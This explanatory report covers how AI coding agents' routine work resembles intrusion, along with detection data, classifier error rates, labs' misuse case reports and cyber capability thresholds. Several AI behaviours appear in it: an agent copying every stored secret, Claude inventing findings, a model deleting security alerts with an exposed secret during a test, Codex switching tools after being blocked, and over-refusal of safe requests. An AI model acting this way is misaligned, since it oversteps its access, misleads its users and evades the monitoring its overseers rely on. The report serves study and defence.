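# Drawing the line between developer automation and offensive cyber capability in AI coding agents

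## Why the same commands serve deployment and intrusion

An AI coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits code and runs commands on a computer to finish a task. A developer types a request in ordinary language, such as "get this app running on a test server", and the agent works out the steps, carries them out, reads the results and tries something else when a step fails. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. They usually run on the developer's machine, with the developer's accounts and permissions.

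Much of what coding agents do is dual use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. An intruder in a company's network also runs scripts, looks for passwords, maps nearby machines and alters files to keep access. A lab that sells a coding agent therefore has to decide which of this work the model should do, for whom, and with what checks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced looser restrictions for vetted users, gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from a developer who wants to patch them or from someone who wants to exploit them. OpenAI also concedes there that restrictions against harm have caused friction for people working in good faith.

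*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers 113 agent systems with security applications and classes 60 of them (53.1%) as directly offensive or broadly dual use. These are specialist tools, so the share does not carry over to general coding agents. However, a general coding agent can still behave much like an attacker while doing routine work.

### Four kinds of overlapping work

Security teams describe intrusions in the vocabulary of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. Its top level consists of tactics, the goals that an intruder pursues at different stages. The version current since October 2026 has 15 tactics for company networks, with 227 techniques beneath them, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Six of the tactics matter most here:

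- execution: running malicious code
- credential access: stealing account names and passwords
- reconnaissance: gathering information for a later operation
- discovery: working out what an environment contains
- persistence: keeping a foothold
- exfiltration: stealing data

Each of MITRE's one-line definitions has "the adversary" as its subject. Without that subject, "trying to figure out your environment" would also describe a new engineer learning the company's systems.

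**Scripting.** A script is a list of commands that a computer runs in order. Developers use scripts to install packages, build programs, run tests and start servers. The matching attack stage is execution. According to MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter*, most systems come with a command line and a scripting language already installed, so an intruder can often use those. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed alerts at customers of the security company Intezer. In a typical case, Codex had run a script that looked for a free network port on the developer's own machine, started a Python program and saved its output to log files. The monitoring software flagged this as a possible reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider command-line access.

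**Credential handling.** Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove their identity to a system. An agent that deploys an app needs them to reach the cloud account, the database and the package registry. An intruder wants them to reach the same systems, and obtaining them is the attack stage called credential access. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that legitimate credentials also make an intruder harder to detect. Engineers at the security company Elastic found Claude Code reading its own login token from the macOS password store with a command that looks alarming in a log, but the product's documentation describes this as expected behaviour. Fishbein reports a case in which an agent needed one token but copied every stored secret on the machine into a temporary file.

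A scan systematically checks a system or network, for example to see which ports on a server accept connections, which processes are running, or which libraries have known flaws. Developers scan to find out why a service isn't responding or what they need to update. The same activity resembles an attacker's reconnaissance when it is done from outside a network, and discovery when it is done from inside. In one agent session, Elastic's engineers saw commands that listed running processes. They rated the listing low in severity by itself and thought it was probably a check that related services were still up.

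A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Agents edit its source code and the configuration files that determine what runs when someone opens, installs or rebuilds the project. Google Cloud warns that such configuration files can run an attacker's code "under the appearance of legitimate project automation", sometimes as soon as a developer opens the project and marks it as trusted. Changing these files resembles execution, and also persistence if the altered file runs again every day. Sending a copy of the repository to another server is a normal part of a release or a backup, but it may be exfiltration if the server belongs to somebody else.

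The overlap between routine administration and intrusion predates AI. In February 2024, CISA and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand published guidance on "living off the land", the practice of attacking a system with the tools already on it (CISA, 2024). Administrators use those tools every day, and security products tend to trust them. CISA's own red teams, whose members attack networks with the owners' permission, frequently worked this way, and defenders rarely detected them. CISA also named automated management jobs and vulnerability scanners as ordinary sources of confusion, since both perform highly privileged actions that can swamp analysts with log entries. In 2025, 82% of the security company CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, which gives an idea of how common such intrusions have become (The Hacker News, 2026).

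Coding agents make this older problem more frequent. They also act under the developer's name, often without the developer knowing which commands they ran. Fishbein observes that before agents, suspicious activity that a machine's user knew nothing about usually pointed to an intruder. Such activity is now weaker evidence of an intrusion.

### Authorisation, target and purpose

Legitimate and harmful uses of a command usually differ in authorisation, target and purpose, which lie outside the command. Authorisation is permission from a system's owner to test, access or change it. The target is the system the command acts on, and the purpose is what the person means to do with the result.

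The command an agent uses to scan the ports at an address is the same whatever the user's purpose. An engineer may be checking her company's test server. A penetration tester, whom a client pays to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, may be working through a list in a signed contract. A stranger may be choosing a victim. The command includes the address but not the owner's name, and it doesn't show whether a contract exists.

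Some commands help distinguish deployment from intrusion by showing their target. The script in Fishbein's example checked ports at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to refer to itself, so it was not probing anyone else's network. But an intruder who already controls the machine could run the same check, so the address doesn't show whether the check was authorised.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about penetration testing and developing exploits (working attacks on a particular flaw) in an account of the safeguards on its model Fable 5. It describes these activities as "part of the day-to-day work of cybersecurity professionals" and says the difference between legitimate and malicious use lies in the context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Anthropic expected to block these activities on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to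 be legitimate. Reading a request more closely cannot establish who the user is or whether they are authorized.

Even detailed context about the machine may not show whether activity is legitimate. Elastic reconstructed several days of activity on one developer's Mac, ending on July 23, 2026. The session, running under Claude Code, logged in to a web address at a free tunnelling service, which makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. It retrieved spending figures, opened another tunnel to a service on the laptop, and installed background jobs to keep the connection alive after a restart. Elastic's engineers had the sequence of events, the destinations and much of the command text. They still thought the activity could be either a developer using an agent to manage his own dashboard remotely or something more serious. They advise analysts to judge the whole session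 instead of single events, keep alerts for such activity switched on, and record both explanations when the evidence supports both.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference it makes when a user states a purpose. The study took 430 tasks built on known software vulnerabilities and put three requests to each of ten models: to analyse a flaw, to write a minimal demonstration that it is real, and to turn it into a working exploit. Analysis was treated as safe and exploits as risky. Three security experts scored each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that would leave an attacker less work, and scores of 3 and 4 counted as risky. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, but they agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. In the remaining comparisons, roughly one in six, they disagreed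 about the request itself, without considering who was making it.

The researchers then chose 50 of the tasks and added a sentence of background to the requests. Depending on the version, the user was doing a lab assignment, worked on a security team, was testing a client's systems or was running a benchmark. Three of the five models hardly changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of safe requests it answered fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the sentence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, with the share falling from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. The lab-assignment sentence produced the lowest figure for both. Fifty tasks make a small sample, but the result is awkward for any policy that relies on what users say about themselves, because a liar can type the same sentence as an honest student. In these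 tests, the sentence made GPT-5.6 Terra more likely to help a liar with a risky request and Claude Opus 5.5 less likely to help a student with a safe one.

Even reliable information about the user would not always show whose purpose an agent is serving. The Hacker News distinguishes agents doing ordinary work, agents run by an attacker, and agents that an attacker has hijacked by planting instructions in material they read. A hijacked agent serves the attacker's purpose while using a legitimate developer's account, machine and permissions.

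### A week of Sophos's endpoint data

Sophos sells security software that monitors the computers, or endpoints, on its customers' networks. The software includes a behavioural engine, a set of rules about what programs do, such as which files they open and which other programs they start. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports which of those rules coding agents set off on Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. The analysts included activity "downstream" of an agent, so a hit also counted if it came from a program the agent had started. They counted unique machines, so a laptop on which an agent set off the same rule two hundred times counted the same as a laptop with one hit.

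Among hits on the rules that block activity, credential access made up 56.2% and execution 28.8%. The third-largest group, at 4.1%, came from a protective mode that Sophos switches on for devices it believes to be under attack. In every case the analysts examined from this group, an agent had tried to run a little-known program, and none of the programs appeared malicious.

Other rules only record what happened, and their hits followed a different pattern. Evasion, meaning attempts to hide activity, accounted for 38.5%, command and control (communication with machines that an attacker has taken over) for 34.0%, and execution for 11.1%. Sophos attributes this to agents making network calls, starting other programs and writing commands in forms that attackers also use.

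One rule accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access blocks. It fires when a program uses Windows' built-in data protection service to decrypt a browser's saved login data. In one case, Claude Code triggered it while using GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills for coding agents. One of those skills lets the agent operate a web browser, and to do this Claude Code ran a PowerShell command that decrypted the saved browser data. The analysts judged this "almost certainly benign" because the agent was automating a browser session, but they still thought the rule should have fired.

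Sophos was less reassuring about a related case, in which Claude Code closed the running browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's credential store, and listed the logins saved in Windows. The user had started the agent with its permission requests turned off. Sophos wrote that listing the saved Windows logins would have been enough on its own to bring in a human analyst.

In the installer example, Codex was trying to download Python from its official website. It used a built-in Windows utility that attackers often use to fetch malicious files, and a rule blocked it. Codex tried variations of the same command, then switched to a second built-in utility about ten minutes after the first attempt, and a different rule blocked that one. The file was harmless, but the switch interested the analysts because changing tools after a failure had been a good sign of a live human attacker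 rather than a fixed script. Agents do this routinely, and it is part of what makes them useful to a developer with a broken installation.

In the startup-folder example, Cursor ran a PowerShell script that tried to place another script in the folder whose contents Windows runs at startup. A rule against persistence blocked the attempt. The file's name suggested that it launched a conversion program, but Sophos did not have its contents and could not confirm its purpose.

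Sophos interprets the data as showing that rules which once fired almost only on malicious activity now also fire on benign agents, but it does not conclude that the rules are obsolete. It had already adjusted a rule, more than five years old, that detects a way of disguising PowerShell commands, because agents happen to format their commands similarly. It would leave other rules unchanged. Its analysts write of the actions these rules detect, "The fact that an AI agent did them does not make them safe." Decrypting browser passwords, for example, exposes them whoever starts the process.

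That position is reasonable, and the examples support it better than the percentages do. The data cover one week, one vendor's customers and one operating system. Sophos does not report the number of machines or the share of hits that proved benign, and it describes the exercise as a first pass. The 56.2% is a share of blocking-rule hits, so it does not mean that agents try to access credentials in more than half of their sessions. The sample excludes sessions in which no rule fired, which may be the great majority.

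### Classifiers and how to count their mistakes

A lab faces a similar detection problem, but it sees the requests to its model and the model's output. Its main tool is a classifier, a separate automated system that judges whether a request or an output is allowed. In the main *CyberDualEval* run, closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, produced 5,614 refusals. Saebo and colleagues traced 5,586 of them to the provider's filters or to an automatic switch to another model, and only 28 to the model itself.

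To define the usual measures, suppose a classifier receives 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful, and flags 28.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Permitted requests | 20 | 970 | 990 |

The base rate is the share of traffic that is harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. A false positive is a permitted request that the classifier flags or blocks. The example has 20, about 2% of the permitted requests. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 8 of 28, or 29%, so most of the people this fairly accurate classifier stops have done nothing wrong.

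Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so test results are easy to misread. In *CyberDualEval*, 703 of the 1,290 requests (54%) count as risky. Saebo and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 refused all 703, which is perfect recall, but also refused about 62% of the 587 safe requests. Its precision, the share of its refusals that were of risky requests, was therefore roughly 66%. If the same error rates applied to traffic in which 1% of requests were harmful, precision would fall below 2%. They would not apply to ordinary coding, because even the benchmark's safe requests are the sort of security tasks that filters look for. But security professionals do make such requests, and the five of seven closed models that refused every risky request also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

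Public figures on real base rates are scarce. Fishbein examined about 16.9 million security alerts, of which about 73,000 (0.43%) concerned AI tools. She classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. A detector with the invented classifier's error rates would catch 12 of those 15 and raise nearly 1,500 false alarms.

A lab could not simply use 0.02% as its own base rate. Fishbein counted alerts, which select for unusual events. The confirmed attacks among them were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, and none was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. Her data also come from companies defending themselves, whereas a lab's customers may include people who opened an account to attack someone else.

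The 5.8% includes agents running with their permission prompts turned off and the agent that copied every stored secret to get at one. No attacker was involved in these sessions, and the developers meant no harm. Flagging them is a false positive if the classifier is meant to catch attackers, but correct if it is meant to stop dangerous actions whoever takes them. The same classifier's precision and recall therefore depend on which aim is chosen.

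## What recorded misuse of coding agents looked like

Most public evidence about attacks carried out with coding agents comes from the companies that make the models. Their investigators can read what an attacker asked for, which victims and police usually can't. The companies publish accounts of some of the operations they shut down, but these accounts leave out misuse that nobody noticed and favour unusual cases. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the cases the company considers most notable and novel.

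### The 2025 extortion case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic tracks the operation as GTG-2002. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands started at $75,000 and occasionally passed $500,000.

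Claude Code worked on every stage of the attack. It looked for weaknesses in thousands of remote-access systems, collected passwords inside networks, and copied and sorted data. It then studied the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes. The operator supplied a file of standing instructions with preferred methods, but Anthropic found that the agent made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take.

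The same file contained a cover story that the operator was testing network security under official support contracts. Much of the work fitted this story, since penetration testers also scan networks, try passwords, list accounts and write up the access they gained. They sometimes disguise their programs as harmless software to test whether a client's defences notice. A ransom note containing the victim's exact financial figures is much harder to explain as a test, and a classifier that saw only the note would have had good grounds to flag it. The list of victims was also suspicious, because few testers work for 17 organisations in such different fields in one month, but only the account's history would have shown this.

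Anthropic's investigators apparently found the case through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which people search for suspicious activity, though the report indicates this only in a remark outside its account of the case. They also used this method to find a Chinese group that targeted Vietnamese telecommunications providers and government databases over nine months. Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts, began building a classifier for this type of activity and another detection method, and gave technical details to selected partners.

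Automatic checks worked better against a North Korean group that opened four accounts in October 2024. Anthropic's systems banned two of them before the group had sent any requests, and the group abandoned the others. The group was using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to North Korea, so the evidence came from the accounts themselves.

### GTG-1002

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a more automated operation, which it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions. MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK.

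The operators built software around Claude Code that split the campaign into small jobs, passed them to separate instances of Claude, and tracked the results. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen credentials, and deciding which data to keep. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

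To get Claude to take part, the operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. Anthropic writes that each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Most of the group's tools were open-source programs that authorised testers also use, so they didn't reveal the misuse either.

That description fits some jobs better than others. Administrators and testers often list the services on a network or check whether a login works. Claude also sorted a company's data by its value to an intelligence service, and a defensive purpose for that is harder to see. Anthropic did not publish the requests, so outsiders can't judge how much any single request revealed about its purpose.

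Sustained activity eventually led to the attack's detection. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. It worked on several targets in parallel and resumed campaigns over multiple days. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it was analysing stolen files. A software company running many agents on a large codebase might produce some of the same patterns, such as high request rates and large inputs. These patterns are more telling when combined with intrusion work against unrelated organisations, but no single request showed that combination.

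Anthropic detected the campaign after the group had launched it. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Anthropic's 2026 cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For five of them, the table lists the steps that had the most plausible innocent explanation and the activity that contradicted it.

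| Group | Targets | What the agents did | Steps that resembled legitimate work | What pointed to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Built tools, ran phishing and organised stolen data, while people chose targets | Registering domains and setting up servers | Rebuilding programs each time security software detected them |
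| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Software providers and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Nearly all the work in one theft affecting more than 40 organisations | Searching public apps for exposed credentials | Using credentials from many owners to copy data in bulk |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations, including government agencies | Ran vulnerability research and reconnaissance around the clock | Testing lab copies of security products | Trying to exploit the same products on government networks |
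| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Tested websites for weaknesses, partly without supervision | Testing applications on a defined list | Repeating one attack against the 30 companies in about four days |
| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations in and around European politics, at least 14 of them breached | Did reconnaissance, reviewed code and helped build software | Building a search engine | Filling it with stolen personal records |

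GTG-10007 is the clearest example of work that looks legitimate when viewed on its own. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive security. Their agents examined the software of network and security products, wrote exploits and tested them on the group's own copies. A researcher planning to report the flaws to the manufacturer could do the same, and the research sessions involved no victim. The group revealed its purpose in a separate stream of work, where it tried to use exploits against products belonging to government organisations.

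One of the attackers in the ShinyHunters cases also claimed to have earned bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws in their systems. The attacker claimed payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he or she had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, proof that a company invited testing would not have shown whether this person meant to report a flaw or exploit it.

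Several groups used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer when a program calls a model. The hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month and rotated between them, so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Such theft weakens the account-level evidence that exposed GTG-1002, because the account may belong to a real company with a long record of ordinary programming. An investigator then has to separate the attacker's requests from the customer's. Anthropic says the attackers took the keys from customers' systems and did not breach its own.

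Anthropic describes no cover story for these five cases, unlike the two from 2025. It says it disrupted each operation, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate, and that for GTG-10007 it also added monitoring to find and ban related accounts. It does not explain how it first noticed the five groups, though in the same report it credits an outside organisation's tip with exposing a Russian influence operation. It is therefore unclear whether its automatic detection had improved since investigators found the 2025 extortion case by hand.

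### Cases from Google, OpenAI and the press

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers described a theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud account and built a system of agents there from a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The system fixed its own errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. Its traffic came from the victim's addresses, so it looked like the victim's own to anyone outside.

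Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, traced this campaign. In another case, an alleged Chinese espionage group was using Gemini, Google's own model, to design an automated penetration-testing system. As the model's provider, Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved, and the group got no further than trying to build the system. The design work alone would not have shown whose networks the group meant to test.

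In November 2025, Google reported that attackers had posed as students and researchers to get restricted information from its models. It disabled their accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

OpenAI's published cases from 2025 mostly concern ChatGPT, which the operators used to write and repair code that they then ran themselves. The cases show how a lab can connect such requests to an attacker. *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking group whose work on malware included debugging code in several languages, a routine task for programmers. For the case studies in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), investigators drew on evidence from outside the conversations. In one case, someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address that was also used to register a ChatGPT account. In another, OpenAI reported that members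 of a group had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminals. In a third, OpenAI found overlaps with a campaign already described by the security company Trellix. OpenAI banned the accounts in all these cases.

At that time, OpenAI concluded that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic's later cases partly support this. None of the operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new kind of technique, but individuals and small groups ran campaigns that would previously have needed teams.

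The operator in a case from June 2026 was even less capable. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that an inexperienced hacker had breached 14 companies and left obvious gaps in his own security. Because he used agents from two labs, neither lab's records would have contained the whole operation. Anthropic's investigators Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, questioned whether technical sophistication and the range of techniques are still good measures of the risk an attacker poses. An attacker who makes crude requests may now be doing a lot of damage. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes an autumn campaign that reached the administration pages of 429 websites and took data from four organisations.

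Some attackers avoid a lab's monitoring altogether. Google suspects a China-linked group of running an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on cloud systems it had broken into, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). No provider sees the requests to such a model. According to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026), which summarises Google's findings, suspected North Korean hackers broke into cryptocurrency companies and changed the settings of the victims' coding agents so that the agents downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access. Because they used the victims' agents, the hackers needed no account of their own with the lab.

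### Doubts about autonomy and evidence

Anthropic has described Claude's autonomy in the 2025 extortion case in two ways. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as OODA Loop quotes him. Three months later, Anthropic wrote in its report on GTG-1002 that humans had been "very much in the loop" in the earlier operation. Both statements can be true if Klein meant that Claude worked on every stage, but many readers would have taken him to mean that it worked alone.

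The 80 to 90% figure for GTG-1002 also needs to be read carefully. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and did not publish a count of tasks or a method for weighting them. High speed is good evidence of automation, but ordinary scripts can be fast too, and the operators' own software did part of the coordination. The figure measures the agents' share of the work, not how well they did it. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. In November 2025, Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

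By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting operations that ran for hours or days with minimal human input. Two days before Anthropic's report, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. The two companies were observing different groups, but they may also have meant different things by autonomy. Even in Anthropic's most automated cases, people generally chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, so the degree of autonomy does not reliably indicate the harm.

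Google's public position changed within weeks. In October it published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), guidance on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using agent-based penetration-testing systems. On November 16 it released the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which announced that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". The accompanying post was titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Google's September statement is therefore out of date as a description of what attackers do.

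Outsiders have had trouble checking the labs' accounts. Security teams normally search their own records for indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints. Anthropic's GTG-1002 report contains none. For the 2025 extortion case, Anthropic shared indicators only with partners, and the instructions and ransom notes it published were simulations. Companies that suspected they were victims could not have used either report to find out.

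The September 2026 report includes indicators for several groups. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, wrote that security experts had largely applauded it, and considered it more detailed than OpenAI's reporting. He also noted that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Without them, outsiders cannot estimate the base rate or tell how much the published cases differ from the rest. The case with the best outside support is GTG-20006's use of hotel Wi-Fi attacks. Two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft had published its own investigation of these attacks and connected them to a branch of the same Russian group. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified", but this is a weak source, and the complaint overlooks Microsoft's investigation.

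David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, defended Anthropic's decision to publish. He argued that the public knew about these operations only because Anthropic had investigated them, and that press coverage treating the findings as a failure of Claude would discourage other companies from sharing theirs. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote.

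## Deciding when a model needs cyber safeguards

Most of the attackers described above used models sold to the public. Before selling a model, a lab has to decide whether the model's hacking ability calls for more protection than the usual rules against misuse. Large labs decide this using capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which their own policies require added safeguards. METR, the research organisation that introduced such policies in 2023, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve developers that had published such a policy.

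California now requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in response, and notes that the law gives developers flexibility in how they carry out safety measures. In practice, each lab sets its own thresholds and decides when a model has reached them.

### The published thresholds

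OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. That version rated the risk that remained after safeguards and allowed a model's release only if that risk was "medium" or below. Version 2, from April 2025, rates the capability itself at two levels, High and Critical, and makes release depend on whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's framework divides cyber risk into two tiers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", and its September 2025 version has one for cyber.

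In the definitions, a hardened system is one whose owners have configured and maintained it to resist attack, and a zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The table's entry for High draws on OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its entry for Critical on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and its entries for the two tiers on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

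| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the work of finding practically useful flaws and exploiting them |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, it builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
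| Anthropic, Tier 1 | It gives "meaningful technical assistance for active cyber operations" with known techniques, but large operations still depend on people |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | It conducts operations "completely and autonomously", with "novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

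OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, when only its own staff and systems can use the model. Anthropic uses its tiers to decide which protections it must develop before a broad release.

Different labs' levels are not equivalent. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level by meeting either of two conditions. Anthropic's Tier 2 combines autonomy, new offensive capabilities and the ability to keep an operation going as circumstances change. A model that could write zero-day exploits for hardened systems, but could not run a long intrusion by itself, might therefore be Critical at OpenAI and still in Tier 1 at Anthropic. Tier 1 is also broad enough that it would include the model in the 2025 GTG-1002 campaign, which still depended on people for its main decisions. Google DeepMind defines its level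 by the harm that would follow, not the tasks a model can complete, so a hacking test alone could not show that a model had reached it.

None of these definitions gives a number for "many" systems or "meaningful" assistance, or lists the defences that make a target "reasonably hardened". A lab has to turn these words into tests, and OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex describes in some detail how the company did this.

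### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold

In December 2025, before any OpenAI model had reached the High level, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that the company was planning as though each new model could. Scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main concern was the models' ability to work for long periods. He added that defended networks would easily catch the brute-force attacks this allowed.

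On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that all of them had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It matched each skill with a test.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | What the test leaves out |
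|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering exploits | Capture-the-flag challenges at professional level | Same level as its successor | No material change | Planning and running a whole campaign |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench: finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% | Flaws in operating systems and other software |
| Attacking from start to finish | Cyber Range: multi-step attacks on simulated networks | 53.33% | 80% | Active defenders and the clutter of a real network |

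OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It could rule out the rating if a model failed any of them, because the model would lack a skill that every severe incident had required. But a model could pass all three and still be unable to attack a defended network. OpenAI had ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex because that model was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed every test, so OpenAI could not rule out the rating. The company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

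The largest change was on the Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. The newer model passed five scenarios that the older one had failed and failed one that the older one had passed. It had 16 attempts at each scenario, and a single success counted as a pass, so its 80% pass rate is the share of scenarios it completed at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. One success in 16 may be enough for an attacker who can fail without consequences, but in a closely monitored network the 15 failures could reveal the attack.

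One of the new successes required GPT-5.3-Codex to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when the testers supplied some of the technical details, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help. In another scenario, it kept control of a machine over unreliable connections, which took a lot of trial and error.

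The model failed three scenarios, which required it to intercept traffic by impersonating trusted parts of a network, move between internal services with stolen credentials, and get past security monitoring. In the third, it at first set off too many alerts to finish. It then found a secret that the test infrastructure had exposed, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI called this "realistic but unintended tradecraft" and closed the gap. The model failed on later attempts, and the scenario counted as a fail. Real networks also expose secrets by accident, so the recorded failure may understate what the model could do against a company with careless security.

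The consistency result is less convincing. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, or 102 runs, so the gap between 87% and 90% amounts to about three runs. If OpenAI judged consistency mainly on this test, a very small difference determined whether it could rule a model out. OpenAI also considers other evidence in its ratings, and the two models' Cyber Range results differed much more.

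Outside testing gave mixed results. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The newer model did slightly worse in vulnerability research and exploitation, at 72% compared with 75%, and the two were about equal at evading detection. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 did as well or better in all three categories, although Irregular ran it with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

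With this evidence, a firm claim that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High would have been hard to defend. Treating it as High was easier to justify because the two possible mistakes had different consequences. OpenAI would be selling a capable attack tool without safeguards if it wrongly withheld them, whereas some developers and security workers would face unnecessary restrictions if it wrongly applied them.

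### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's models stayed at High for the next five months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits. The models could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves, so OpenAI did not consider them Critical.

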